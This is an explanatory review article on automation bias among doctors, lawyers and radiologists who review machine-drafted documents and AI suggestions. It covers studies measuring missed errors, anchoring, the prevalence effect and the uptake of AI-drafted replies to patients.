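# Automation bias in human review of machine-drafted documents and drift in reviewers' standards

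## What automation bias is and how review of a machine draft is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking it, even when other available information contradicts it. Psychologists first studied it in aircraft cockpits. It now also matters for doctors, lawyers and judges, who increasingly sign documents that a language model drafted, such as notes of medical visits, replies to patients, court filings and judicial opinions. A qualified person reads the draft before it takes effect, and everyone who later uses the document relies on that person to catch the model's errors.

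In a single review, a person can miss an error they could have caught. Over the years, people who review machine text may also come to accept or reward different things in the same text (standards drift). Testing for either requires measurement, but the figures that are easiest to collect, such as how often people accept a draft or how much of it they change, mostly measure something else.

### From draft to signature

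A medical visit note now often begins with an ambient scribe, software that records the visit and drafts the note from the conversation. The physician reads the draft, edits it where needed and approves it, and it then becomes part of the patient's record. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, describe a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 clinic notes. The physicians found drafts that reported an electrocardiogram as an echocardiogram, added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain when this was not the plan, or left out a CT scan the doctor had discussed.

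A court filing can go through the same steps. A lawyer gives a model the facts and asks for an argument, and the model returns several pages with citations to earlier cases. The lawyer reads the draft, looks up the cases, rewrites what is weak, then signs and files. Looking up the cases matters because the draft may contain a hallucinated citation, which refers to a case or quotation the model invented. The lawyer has an advantage over the doctor here because anyone can read a published case, while the doctor must check much of a visit note against a memory of the conversation.

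A doctor who signs the note with the aspirin still in it makes an error of commission, which means accepting something wrong in the draft. A doctor who signs without noticing that the CT scan is missing makes an error of omission, which means failing to notice that the draft lacks something it should have included. A lawyer makes the same errors by filing the invented case or by overlooking the absence of a real one that the argument needed. Both terms describe what the reviewer does, so an invented diagnosis in a draft becomes an error of commission only when a reviewer accepts it. An error still in the document after review is a residual error. Omissions may be harder to catch because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing, with no wrong words to look at. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, draws this point from simulation studies.

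### Where the concept comes from

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about process plants and flight decks, where engineers had automated the routine work and left a human operator to watch for trouble. She pointed out that engineers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job. She also held that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. This reduced monitoring of a machine that has usually been right was later called automation complacency.

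The term "automation bias" comes from research with pilots in the 1990s. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. They described the bias as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". On this account, the pilot can see the other instruments but uses the machine's cue as a mental shortcut instead of reading them.

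The cleanest demonstration of automation bias is an experiment that Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA. In it, 80 undergraduates kept a simulated aircraft on target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. They knew that the aid could fail and that their other instruments were always accurate. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, even though their gauges contradicted those instructions.

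It is tempting to conclude that they thought too highly of the aid. They didn't: it was right about 94% of the time, and their average guess was roughly 81%. A person can hold a fairly low opinion of a machine and still let it do the looking. (Students at a simulator have much less at stake than a doctor or a lawyer, so the size of the effect should not be carried over to documents. The design can be.)

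Researchers treated complacency and automation bias as separate topics until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed both literatures in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They argued that the two phenomena overlap and that attention is central to both. They concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, that both phenomena occur in experts as well as novices, and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias.

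The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of current knowledge that more than 100 experts helped guide, defines automation bias much as above, as over-reliance on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. It states that evidence of the bias in work with generative AI has accumulated since the previous edition in January 2025, and that the bias's size and persistence appear to vary by task, interface and accountability. A miss rate from a cockpit, or from one hospital's message inbox, is therefore a poor guide to the rate somewhere else.

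Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who reported feeling accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but this was an after-the-fact comparison, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

### Counting the errors that remain

The number of errors that reach a signed document depends on the drafts as well as on the reviewer. If each faulty draft contains one error, the arithmetic is:

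residual errors = drafts × error rate × (1 − detection rate) + errors the reviewer adds

The error rate is the share of drafts that contain an error. The detection rate is the share of errors that the reviewer finds and corrects. The last term covers mistakes the reviewer introduces, for instance when a doctor replaces a correct dose with a misremembered one. The table omits this term and uses invented figures for 1,000 drafts.

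| Error rate | Detection rate | Errors in drafts | Caught | Remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 60% | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 1% | 30% | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 3% | 30% | 30 | 9 | 21 |

Better drafts can weaken review and still leave fewer errors in the signed documents. From the first row to the second, the model improves and the reviewer becomes half as good at catching its errors, but the signed documents go from 20 errors to 7. No decline in review could undo this particular improvement, because the better model makes only 10 errors in total.

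They can also leave more errors. In the third row, the model's error rate falls only to 3%, and the same decline in detection leaves 21 errors, one more than at the start. The number of remaining errors drops only if the model's error rate falls by a larger factor than the share of errors reviewers miss rises. Errors also differ in severity. If a new model stops making obvious mistakes but still makes subtle, dangerous ones, 7 remaining errors could do more harm than 20.

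In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid did worse than students without it on the events where it failed, but better overall. On average, they responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for students without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it was silent or wrong, so someone who looked only at those 12 would have recommended removing it.

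The Davis pilot provides values for only part of the formula. Physicians assessed 356 of the drafts and found an error with potential for serious harm in 19 of them, or 5.3%. If that rate held for all 7,545 notes, about 400 drafts contained such an error. At a detection rate of 60%, about 160 of those errors would have remained in the record, compared with about 40 at 90%. Taylor and colleagues did not measure the detection rate, so it is unclear which figure is closer. The 5.3% is also uncertain, because the physicians were judging drafts of their own visits and the count omits any error they failed to notice.

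### Why edits and minutes do not measure detection

The acceptance rate is the share of drafts that a reviewer signs without changes. Suppose that 5 of 100 drafts contain an error. A careful reviewer who corrects those 5 accepts 95, but so does a careless one who misses every error and rewords 5 correct drafts for style. The acceptance rate is therefore informative only when the error rate is known from another source. If 5% of drafts are known to be wrong and a reviewer accepts 98%, the reviewer must have missed errors in at least 3% of all drafts.

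Edit distance, the amount of text a reviewer changes, reflects some of the reviewer's work but doesn't distinguish corrections from changes of style. In the Davis pilot, the scribe's vendor counted every word that the physician added, deleted or replaced and divided the total by the number of words in the final note. By this measure, a physician who corrects "echocardiogram" to "electrocardiogram" in a 400-word note has edited 0.25% of it, while one who rewords 60 words for style has edited 15%, or sixty times as much. The content analysis *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* contains a similar objection to text-similarity scores, which give a total for the whole note without identifying the content that changed.

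Clinicians edit drafts for many reasons besides correcting errors. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found legal and organisational reasons as well as clinical ones. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced passages, they more often introduced words of uncertainty than removed them, which may reflect medical caution, legal caution or habit. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 encounters and estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one ungrounded edit, a change based on information the model never had. A doctor who adds a laboratory result that was unavailable to the AI scribe improves the note, but that edit is little evidence of whether the same doctor would notice a wrong dose.

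Time spent is no better as a measure of review. Doctors in *Editing with AI* (2025) took 52.0 seconds per answer to a patient's question when they wrote it themselves and 27.9 seconds when they edited a model's draft. Some of the saving must come from less typing, but some may come from less checking, and the two cannot be separated from the total time alone. Similarly, managers made plant operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Asking reviewers afterwards what they checked does not help much either, because Mosier's pilots sometimes "remembered" confirming cues that had never been there.

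Investigators can measure detection by using errors that someone other than the reviewer knows about. One way is to plant mistakes in drafts, give the drafts to reviewers in the ordinary way, and count how many mistakes they correct. Skitka's twelve failures worked this way. The method gives an exact denominator for the detection rate, and it can cover omissions if the investigator deletes something that belonged in the draft. However, planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a model really makes, and reviewers who know they are in a study may read more closely than they would at the end of a clinic. Planting errors in live records also requires a reliable way of removing them afterward.

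The other way is an independent check, in which a second person compares both the draft and the signed version with the source, such as a recording of the visit or the text of the cited cases, and counts the errors in each. *For the record* cites a result of this kind, in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, a drop of nearly nine tenths if the two figures count the same thing. But misheard words are often easier to spot than a fluent invented sentence, because they look wrong on the page. Second readers also miss errors, so an independent check tends to undercount them.

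The results of a review study also depend on what the second reader is asked to judge. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), supervising physicians edited notes written by an AI system and by human clinicians, and they consistently corrected invented details. An independent panel then compared the edited and unedited versions and found no statistically significant improvement in measures such as the appropriateness of the diagnoses and management plans. These findings can both be true, because a rating of overall quality may hardly change when a reviewer removes one false sentence. A study of how well reviewers detect errors therefore has to count the false sentences.

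### When relying on the draft is justified

To attribute a missed error to automation bias, a study needs a comparison with people who do the same task unaided. Doctors made mistakes in notes they wrote themselves, and some of the errors they miss in a draft are ones they would have made without it. The 0.18 in Skitka's experiment is as important as the 2.44 because it shows that the events were easy to notice for students who had no aid.

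Light checking is sometimes reasonable. A check is worth making when the chance of an error, times the chance that the check would find it, times the harm the error would do, outweighs the time and effort it takes. When drafts improve from 5% errors to 1%, the same check is worth a fifth as much, and a reviewer may be sensible to spend the time on something else. Alberdi (2009) objected to the word "complacency" on related grounds, arguing that what looks like slackness may often come from how people make decisions under uncertainty, case by case, with the skills and the tool they have. This defence does not apply to Skitka's students, who knew that the gauges were right, but a doctor who half remembers a conversation from four hours ago often has no comparable source to check the draft against.

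In the Davis pilot, physicians made no edits to 14.9% of the notes for which the vendor had data. This figure alone does not show whether they were rubber-stamping drafts. In a separate sample that physicians assessed for quality, 68% of the drafts raised no concern, so there were probably more than enough sound drafts to account for every unedited note. It is equally possible that some unedited notes contained a serious error and nobody checked. Finding out would require comparing those notes with what was said during the visits.

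## Why reviewers miss errors in a draft

Reviewers miss errors for several reasons, only some of which are specific to machine-written drafts. A draft gives reviewers an answer before they have worked out their own. When drafts are usually right, reviewers turn their attention elsewhere, and people tend to overlook rare errors. Fluent prose may make a false sentence look true, and a missing fact leaves nothing on the page to notice. Pay and liability affect how hard reviewers check, but even those who are trying can miss errors for the other reasons given here.

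Researchers have tested most of them on images or simulated tasks. Far fewer experiments use text from a language model, and most of those involve advice about a diagnosis rather than a document that someone has to sign.

### Starting from the machine's answer

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a first answer when correcting it. Researchers can test for it by giving people machine advice either before or after they commit to their own answer. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues did this in two experiments, reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), in which participants judged defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice affected their judgements, particularly when they saw it before making up their own minds.

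Physicians show a similar pattern with generated text. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which people deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first. Physicians deferred particularly strongly when they saw a language model's explanation before making their own judgement. The researchers had not expected to see this effect so clearly in experienced clinicians.

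Someone who reviews a draft normally sees the machine's answer first. A doctor who reads an ambient scribe's note has at least met the patient and can compare the note with their own view. A lawyer who asks a model for an argument may not already know which cases it should cite. Anchoring should therefore be stronger for the lawyer, though this is an inference, since neither group of researchers studied drafts.

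A draft written by a person would probably influence reviewers in a similar way. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount under either label. Some of what researchers call automation bias may be a general tendency to accept advice, which a law firm would not avoid by going back to drafts from junior associates.

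### Looking less closely

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eye movements of 10 readers from the British breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 cases unaided, then read the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious regions. In the 14 cases where the tool missed a cancer, the median share of cancers the readers identified fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool.

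The readers also looked at these images a little less actively, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. That is a drop of about 6%, while the share of cancers they missed roughly doubled. Less looking is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Some readers may have looked in the right place and treated the missing mark as evidence that nothing was wrong. (An average over the whole image could also hide a larger change around the tumour.)

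Reading time went up with the number of marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a median of 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. This fits the idea that readers pay closer attention when they see marks and less when they see none, although cases with many marks may also be harder to read.

Readers may also have become less willing to call anything suspicious in the second round, which would explain why they found fewer cancers and cleared more healthy women. On 14 healthy cases where the tool raised a false alarm, they correctly cleared 21% unaided and 39% with the tool. Every reader used the tool in the second round, so the design cannot fully separate the tool's effect from the effect of order.

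### Looking for something rare

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it rarely appears. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and it occurs even when no machine is involved. In the original experiment, Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in simulated baggage. When the researchers cut the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of the targets instead of 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

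Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) report the best test in real work in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of an urban hospital's screening service, slowly enough that cancers stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases were positive. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers in ordinary work than in that session. The images were the same, so their difficulty cannot explain the gap. However, radiologists may read more carefully in a special session than on a normal working day.

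Reviewers may miss errors partly out of habit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) explains that after many searches that turn up nothing, people answer "nothing here" faster and sometimes stop too early. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches in which a target appeared 10% or 50% of the time. They attribute most misses of rare targets among their 60 participants to lapses of attention. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes the tendency to miss rare targets as particularly stubborn and notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too.

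People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, but they can still miss fewer in total. At Wolfe's miss rates, someone who searches 1,000 bags misses 35 of 500 targets when half the bags contain one, and 3 of 10 when 1% do. Similarly, a better draft can have fewer errors left after review even if the reviewer catches a smaller share of them.

Applying the findings on medical images to drafts is an inference. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) points out that earlier vigilance studies used brief signals, whereas a medical image stays in view until the expert moves on. A page of text also stays in view, so the image studies are a better comparison than the vigilance studies. But a reviewer usually can't spot a false sentence by its appearance and has to check it against memory or another document. Reviewers of drafts probably show a prevalence effect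 too, but its size could be quite different.

### Fluent errors and missing facts

A language model's errors appear in the same confident prose as the rest of its text. In *Black Box Warning*, Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 for a plan to treat a patient with HIV and cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection around the brain. The plan was detailed and well organised, but it advised starting HIV drugs within two weeks, which a randomized trial had found increased deaths. It also put drugs ahead of draining fluid to reduce pressure in the skull, contrary to guidelines.

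When Schwartz and colleagues asked the newer GPT-4 to assess the plan, it did so favourably. They argue that the plan's fluent, authoritative style could easily lead a non-expert to overlook the errors. Current models may well get this case right, but a reviewer without specialist knowledge would have the same difficulty spotting any errors these models still make.

Fluent prose may plausibly make reviewers miss errors, but Sánchez found no study that tested this directly. A good test would put identical errors into a polished draft and a clumsy one, then compare how many reviewers catch in each. The closest evidence on clinical documents is a pilot described in Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. Residents there edited a smaller share of AI-written hospital summaries than of physician-written ones, yet senior doctors flagged more inaccuracies in the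 AI drafts. Polished prose could explain why residents edited the AI drafts less often, but so could anchoring or their appreciation of the time saved.

Schwartz and colleagues also predict that doctors who use a model's advice will make errors of omission, such as failing to remove a central venous catheter from a patient with a *Candida* bloodstream infection. Skitka's students missed more events when their aid did not alert them, and Taib's readers missed more cancers when the tool did not mark them. In both experiments, participants could still see the evidence, but if a scribe leaves a CT scan out of a visit note, the doctor can notice the omission only by remembering the scan. Omissions in text are therefore probably harder to catch than these experiments suggest.

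In experiments with a simulated medical task, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) found no evidence that the type of AI error, a false alarm or a miss, changed how readily people followed the system. People do not necessarily trust a machine's silence more than its positive statements. However, the participants were not medical experts, and they may not have seen one type of error as more serious than the other.

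### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

Sánchez considers *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, the clearest estimate of automation bias among clinicians. In the experiment, 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to categories of the BI-RADS scale, which guides the next steps in a patient's care. An apparent AI system suggested a category for each image. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

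| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced readers judged an average of about 2.4 of the 12 misleading images correctly, and very experienced readers about 5.5. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, an account from RSNA, the radiological society that publishes the journal. Inexperienced readers were also significantly more likely than either other group to follow a suggestion that was too high, which could lead to needless follow-up for a healthy patient.

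Dratsch and colleagues simulated an AI system and made it wrong on 30% of the 40 test images, far more often than systems in clinical use. It is hard to say how this error rate affected the results. Frequent mistakes give radiologists more chances to become suspicious, so a system that is nearly always right might mislead them more when it fails. The ratings also had no consequences for patients, and a radiologist with a real patient may check more carefully.

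The table also compares right advice with wrong advice, without a baseline for no advice. Right suggestions probably helped, so unaided accuracy would likely lie between the two columns, and the harm from a wrong suggestion would be smaller than the full gap. Another imaging study did have a baseline. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy below that baseline, to 61.7%. Accuracy was 63.9% when explanations accompanied the biased predictions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

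### Physicians who had learned about the risk

Knowing that models make mistakes does not reliably keep a reviewer from missing them. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomized trial of physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The results appeared in a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, and then in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2026.

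Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unmodified recommendations, and the other half could consult versions in which the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six cases. Participants did not have to use the model, but about 70% of each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in.

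The group given sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and the group given flawed ones scored 73.3%. The preprint reports an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group also named the correct leading diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second. Only three of the six cases contained planted errors. If the scores are averages across all six and the groups did equally well on the other three, the difference on the faulty cases was about 28 points.

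Every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. Untrained physicians might have done worse. The trial does show that these physicians were still vulnerable to flawed advice in generated text after training, even though they were free to ignore it. It doesn't show why. The recommendations may have anchored the physicians, sounded convincing, or spared them some work.

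*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a second trial, in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a colour-coded rating of each recommendation, and it scored 7.6 points higher. Some of these physicians could apparently do better once they had a signal of where to look. But they may have relied on the ratings for some of their judgments, so the result is only weak evidence that inattention was the original problem.

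### When people reject good advice

People also make the opposite mistake and reject correct machine advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* summarises the work of Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make an error, even though it significantly outperformed humans. The trade magazine Medical Economics reported in August 2026 that roughly 75% of studies on the topic had found aversion and that it was strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians.

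*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which fifty physicians worked through difficult written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. As Sánchez recounts, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians with access to the model would have done much better by copying its answers. Goh and colleagues suggest that some dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or wrote poor prompts, but the trial did not measure the reason.

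These findings are compatible with automation bias. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) describes a general pattern in research on diagnostic automation, in which people depend more on a machine as it becomes more reliable, but less than the improvement warrants. A person can therefore rely too little on a good system overall and still accept a particular mistake it makes.

Dratsch's table shows both faults. When the suggestion was correct, inexperienced readers departed from it and gave a wrong rating about 20% of the time, and very experienced readers did so about 18% of the time. The very experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions far better without rejecting more of the correct ones, which more suspicion of machines alone would not explain. They were better at telling good suggestions from bad, and a general warning to trust AI less would not give reviewers that skill.

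Whether people trust a machine too little or too much seems to depend partly on what they have seen it do. Dietvorst's participants had watched the algorithm fail, while Dratsch's readers began with ten correct suggestions. A reviewer who overlooks the errors in a model's drafts doesn't see the failures that would make them more careful, so their trust can grow while mistakes get through.

Whether the physician or the model answers first also matters. A physician who has already made a diagnosis may anchor on it and dismiss a correct suggestion, while one who starts from the model's answer may do too little to correct it. The effort of checking probably matters as well. Sánchez suggests that a radiologist can inspect a marked region with little effort, whereas checking a generated diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. If this hypothesis is right, it would help explain why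 physicians find it hard to tell when to trust a model.

Distrust also takes more work to act on with a draft than with advice. A person who distrusts advice can usually ignore it, but a reviewer who distrusts a draft has to check sources and rewrite sentences, because the draft goes into the record as it stands unless someone changes it. Algorithm aversion therefore probably protects less against errors in document review than its frequency in experiments on advice suggests. For example, a doctor who is sceptical of the scribe can still sign its notes when six are left at the end of a clinic.

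## How clinicians review drafted replies to patients

A sceptical doctor can more easily avoid using a drafted reply to a patient than a drafted visit note. Many replies need only two or three sentences, so a doctor who dislikes the model's draft can delete it and write another in a minute or two. In most live pilots, clinicians left most drafts unused. But in simulations where researchers asked doctors to edit drafts, the doctors let serious errors through and kept much of the model's advice.

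### The decision inside a draft

Nearly 90% of American health systems have a patient portal, a secure website where patients can message their care team (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025, *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*). Patients use it to ask about symptoms, test results and refills. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Dutch university hospital added AI-drafted replies to its portal. One model sorted each message into a category, such as test results or medications. GPT-4 then drafted a reply from the message, the instructions for that category and part of the patient's chart, including age, allergies and current drugs. The clinician saw the message with the draft and could start from the draft or a blank page, but could not send the draft immediately.

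A reply to a patient often settles a medical question, such as whether the patient should come in today, so reviewing a draft takes more than improving its wording. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and was worried about constant nausea. The model's draft suggested that the drug might require some adjustment in her diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she might be pregnant.

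Models tend to put more medical decisions into a reply than clinicians do. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared clinicians' replies with drafts from three small open models. About 36% of the clinicians' replies asked about symptoms, compared with 2% of the drafts, and 19% contained a treatment plan, compared with 82% of the drafts. When the prompt explained the elements of a good reply, 26% of the drafts asked about symptoms, but the drafts still proposed treatment about as often.

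### Four faulty drafts

In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether physicians catch mistakes in drafts. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with a drafted reply to review and edit. Four of the drafts contained serious errors, described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One had a typo in a medication's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth responded to a child with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as if the child had a stomach virus.

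Only five of the 20 physicians flagged the ketoacidosis, and one caught all four errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the faulty drafts. According to epocrates, between 13 and 15 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error. These figures imply that about 13 physicians missed each of the three errors other than the ketoacidosis.

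Seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35–45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four per draft must have edited the text without fixing the error. An audit that counted every edited draft as reviewed would have passed these replies.

In a survey afterwards, 15 of the 20 physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use and 18 agreed that they were trustworthy. Nineteen had missed at least one error, so at least 14 physicians had sent a faulty reply and still considered the drafts safe. A hospital therefore cannot use its doctors' confidence in the drafts as evidence that they catch the errors.

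The physicians always had a draft when they answered these messages, so the simulation cannot measure how many errors the drafts caused. A doctor working without a draft might also give outdated vaccine advice. It seems less likely that 15 of 20 would have missed the ketoacidosis, since the child's message described textbook signs of it. The miss rate could also differ in practice, where the patients are real but doctors have less time and faulty drafts may be rarer than four in 18.

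### Anchoring or good advice?

*The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) examined how drafts affect the content of doctors' replies. Six radiation oncologists first answered messages from invented cancer patients as they normally would. They then edited GPT-4's drafts to make them clinically acceptable to send. The doctors' unaided replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160.

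The edited replies also had much the same content as the drafts. Chen and colleagues sorted the content of every reply into ten categories, such as patient education and instructions to come in for evaluation. The mix of categories in the edited replies did not differ significantly from that in the drafts, but it differed clearly from that in the replies doctors wrote themselves. Doctors also agreed with each other more when they edited drafts than when they wrote their own replies. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete, rose from 0.10 to 0.52.

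Chen and colleagues suggest that the drafts anchored the doctors, who may have adopted the model's assessment instead of using the model to phrase their own. But the doctors may have just thought the advice was good. The drafts contained more education, self-care advice and plans for what to do if symptoms changed than the doctors' own replies did. A busy oncologist might approve of these additions but not have time to type them. The doctors considered 58% of the drafts safe and usable without edits, according to Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs*.

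The rise in agreement does not distinguish between these explanations. Two doctors who start from the same 169-word draft and change few words will send similar replies whether the advice is good or bad. Chen and colleagues also asked doctors for an acceptable reply, rather than the one they would have written themselves, so a doctor could follow the instructions and still leave in advice they would never have thought to give.

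The drafts' omissions are better evidence for anchoring than their additions. The drafts were less likely than the doctors' own replies to include instructions to come in, urgently or otherwise, or the doctor's next steps. The appeal of extra advice explains why doctors kept the additions, but not why they would leave out instructions they normally gave. The edited replies closely matched the drafts, which suggests that doctors often did leave these instructions out, although the published comparison covers the whole mix of content and not this category alone. In 12 of 156 assessments, the physicians judged that the draft posed a risk of severe harm or death, mostly because the urgency of the problem was assessed or conveyed incorrectly.

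A direct test of anchoring would give doctors the same patient message with a draft advising the patient either to come in today or to wait. Doctors who were only taking good advice would keep the right draft and correct the wrong one, while anchored doctors would move towards whichever draft they saw. Chen and colleagues did not alter drafts in this way. Biro's simulation did half of this test by giving physicians wrong drafts, which they usually failed to correct. Together, the two simulations make it likely that drafts sometimes replace the doctor's judgement, but neither shows how often.

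### Most drafts go unused

Clinicians in live pilots defer to the model much less. Hu and colleagues list pilots where clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts. In the 17.5% pilot, clinicians sent only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covered 35 studies of drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. It also found low uptake in live pilots, along with a nearly universal need for edits and inconsistent time savings.

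*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 staff at a large health system in New York used 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies over ten months. The median response took 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without one, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. Even this 24-second saving may not come from the drafts, since staff chose when to use them and may have chosen the easier messages. The system also drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that received no response, which gave staff more text to review.

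Clinicians at the Dutch hospital kept a meaningful part of the draft in about 25% of all replies, which is not far from the American figures. They started from the draft in 529 of 919 replies (58%), but the final text matched it by 10% or more, on a measure of shared words, in only 227 of those (43%). Some clinicians may have opened a draft by accident and then deleted it. Uptake varied by specialty, from 21% in oncology to 100% in orthopaedics.

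Clinicians there who kept part of the draft wrote faster, but they took longer to begin. The table gives median times in seconds, so the first two columns do not add up to the third.

| How the clinician replied | Before starting the reply | Writing | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From a blank page | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| From the draft, keeping little of it | 54 | 100 | 171 |
| From the draft, keeping 10% or more | 53 | 74 | 153 |

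Clinicians probably spent the extra time before starting on reading the draft, and it used up nearly all the time they saved on typing. The four-second difference in total time between the first and last rows was not statistically significant.

Low uptake limits the harm drafts can do, because an error in a deleted draft reaches the patient only if the doctor repeats it. A doctor who reads a draft before deleting it may still adopt its framing of the problem. Replies that Dutch clinicians wrote from scratch shared few words with the drafts, but two replies can give the same advice in different words. These pilots recorded use, editing, time and opinions but not errors in the replies patients received, so they do not show how often clinicians caught errors in the drafts.

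### How much editing a draft needs

A Dartmouth article warns that doctors may spend more time editing drafts than they would spend writing replies, and describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations. Seegmiller and colleagues trained models on 144,000 of the conversations and tested them on three sets totalling 700 messages. They compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written to the same message, and used another model to identify what the clinician would need to delete and add to turn the draft into that reply. No clinician edited the drafts. The hospital did not use the models for live messages, although the article describes a portal that uses them this way.

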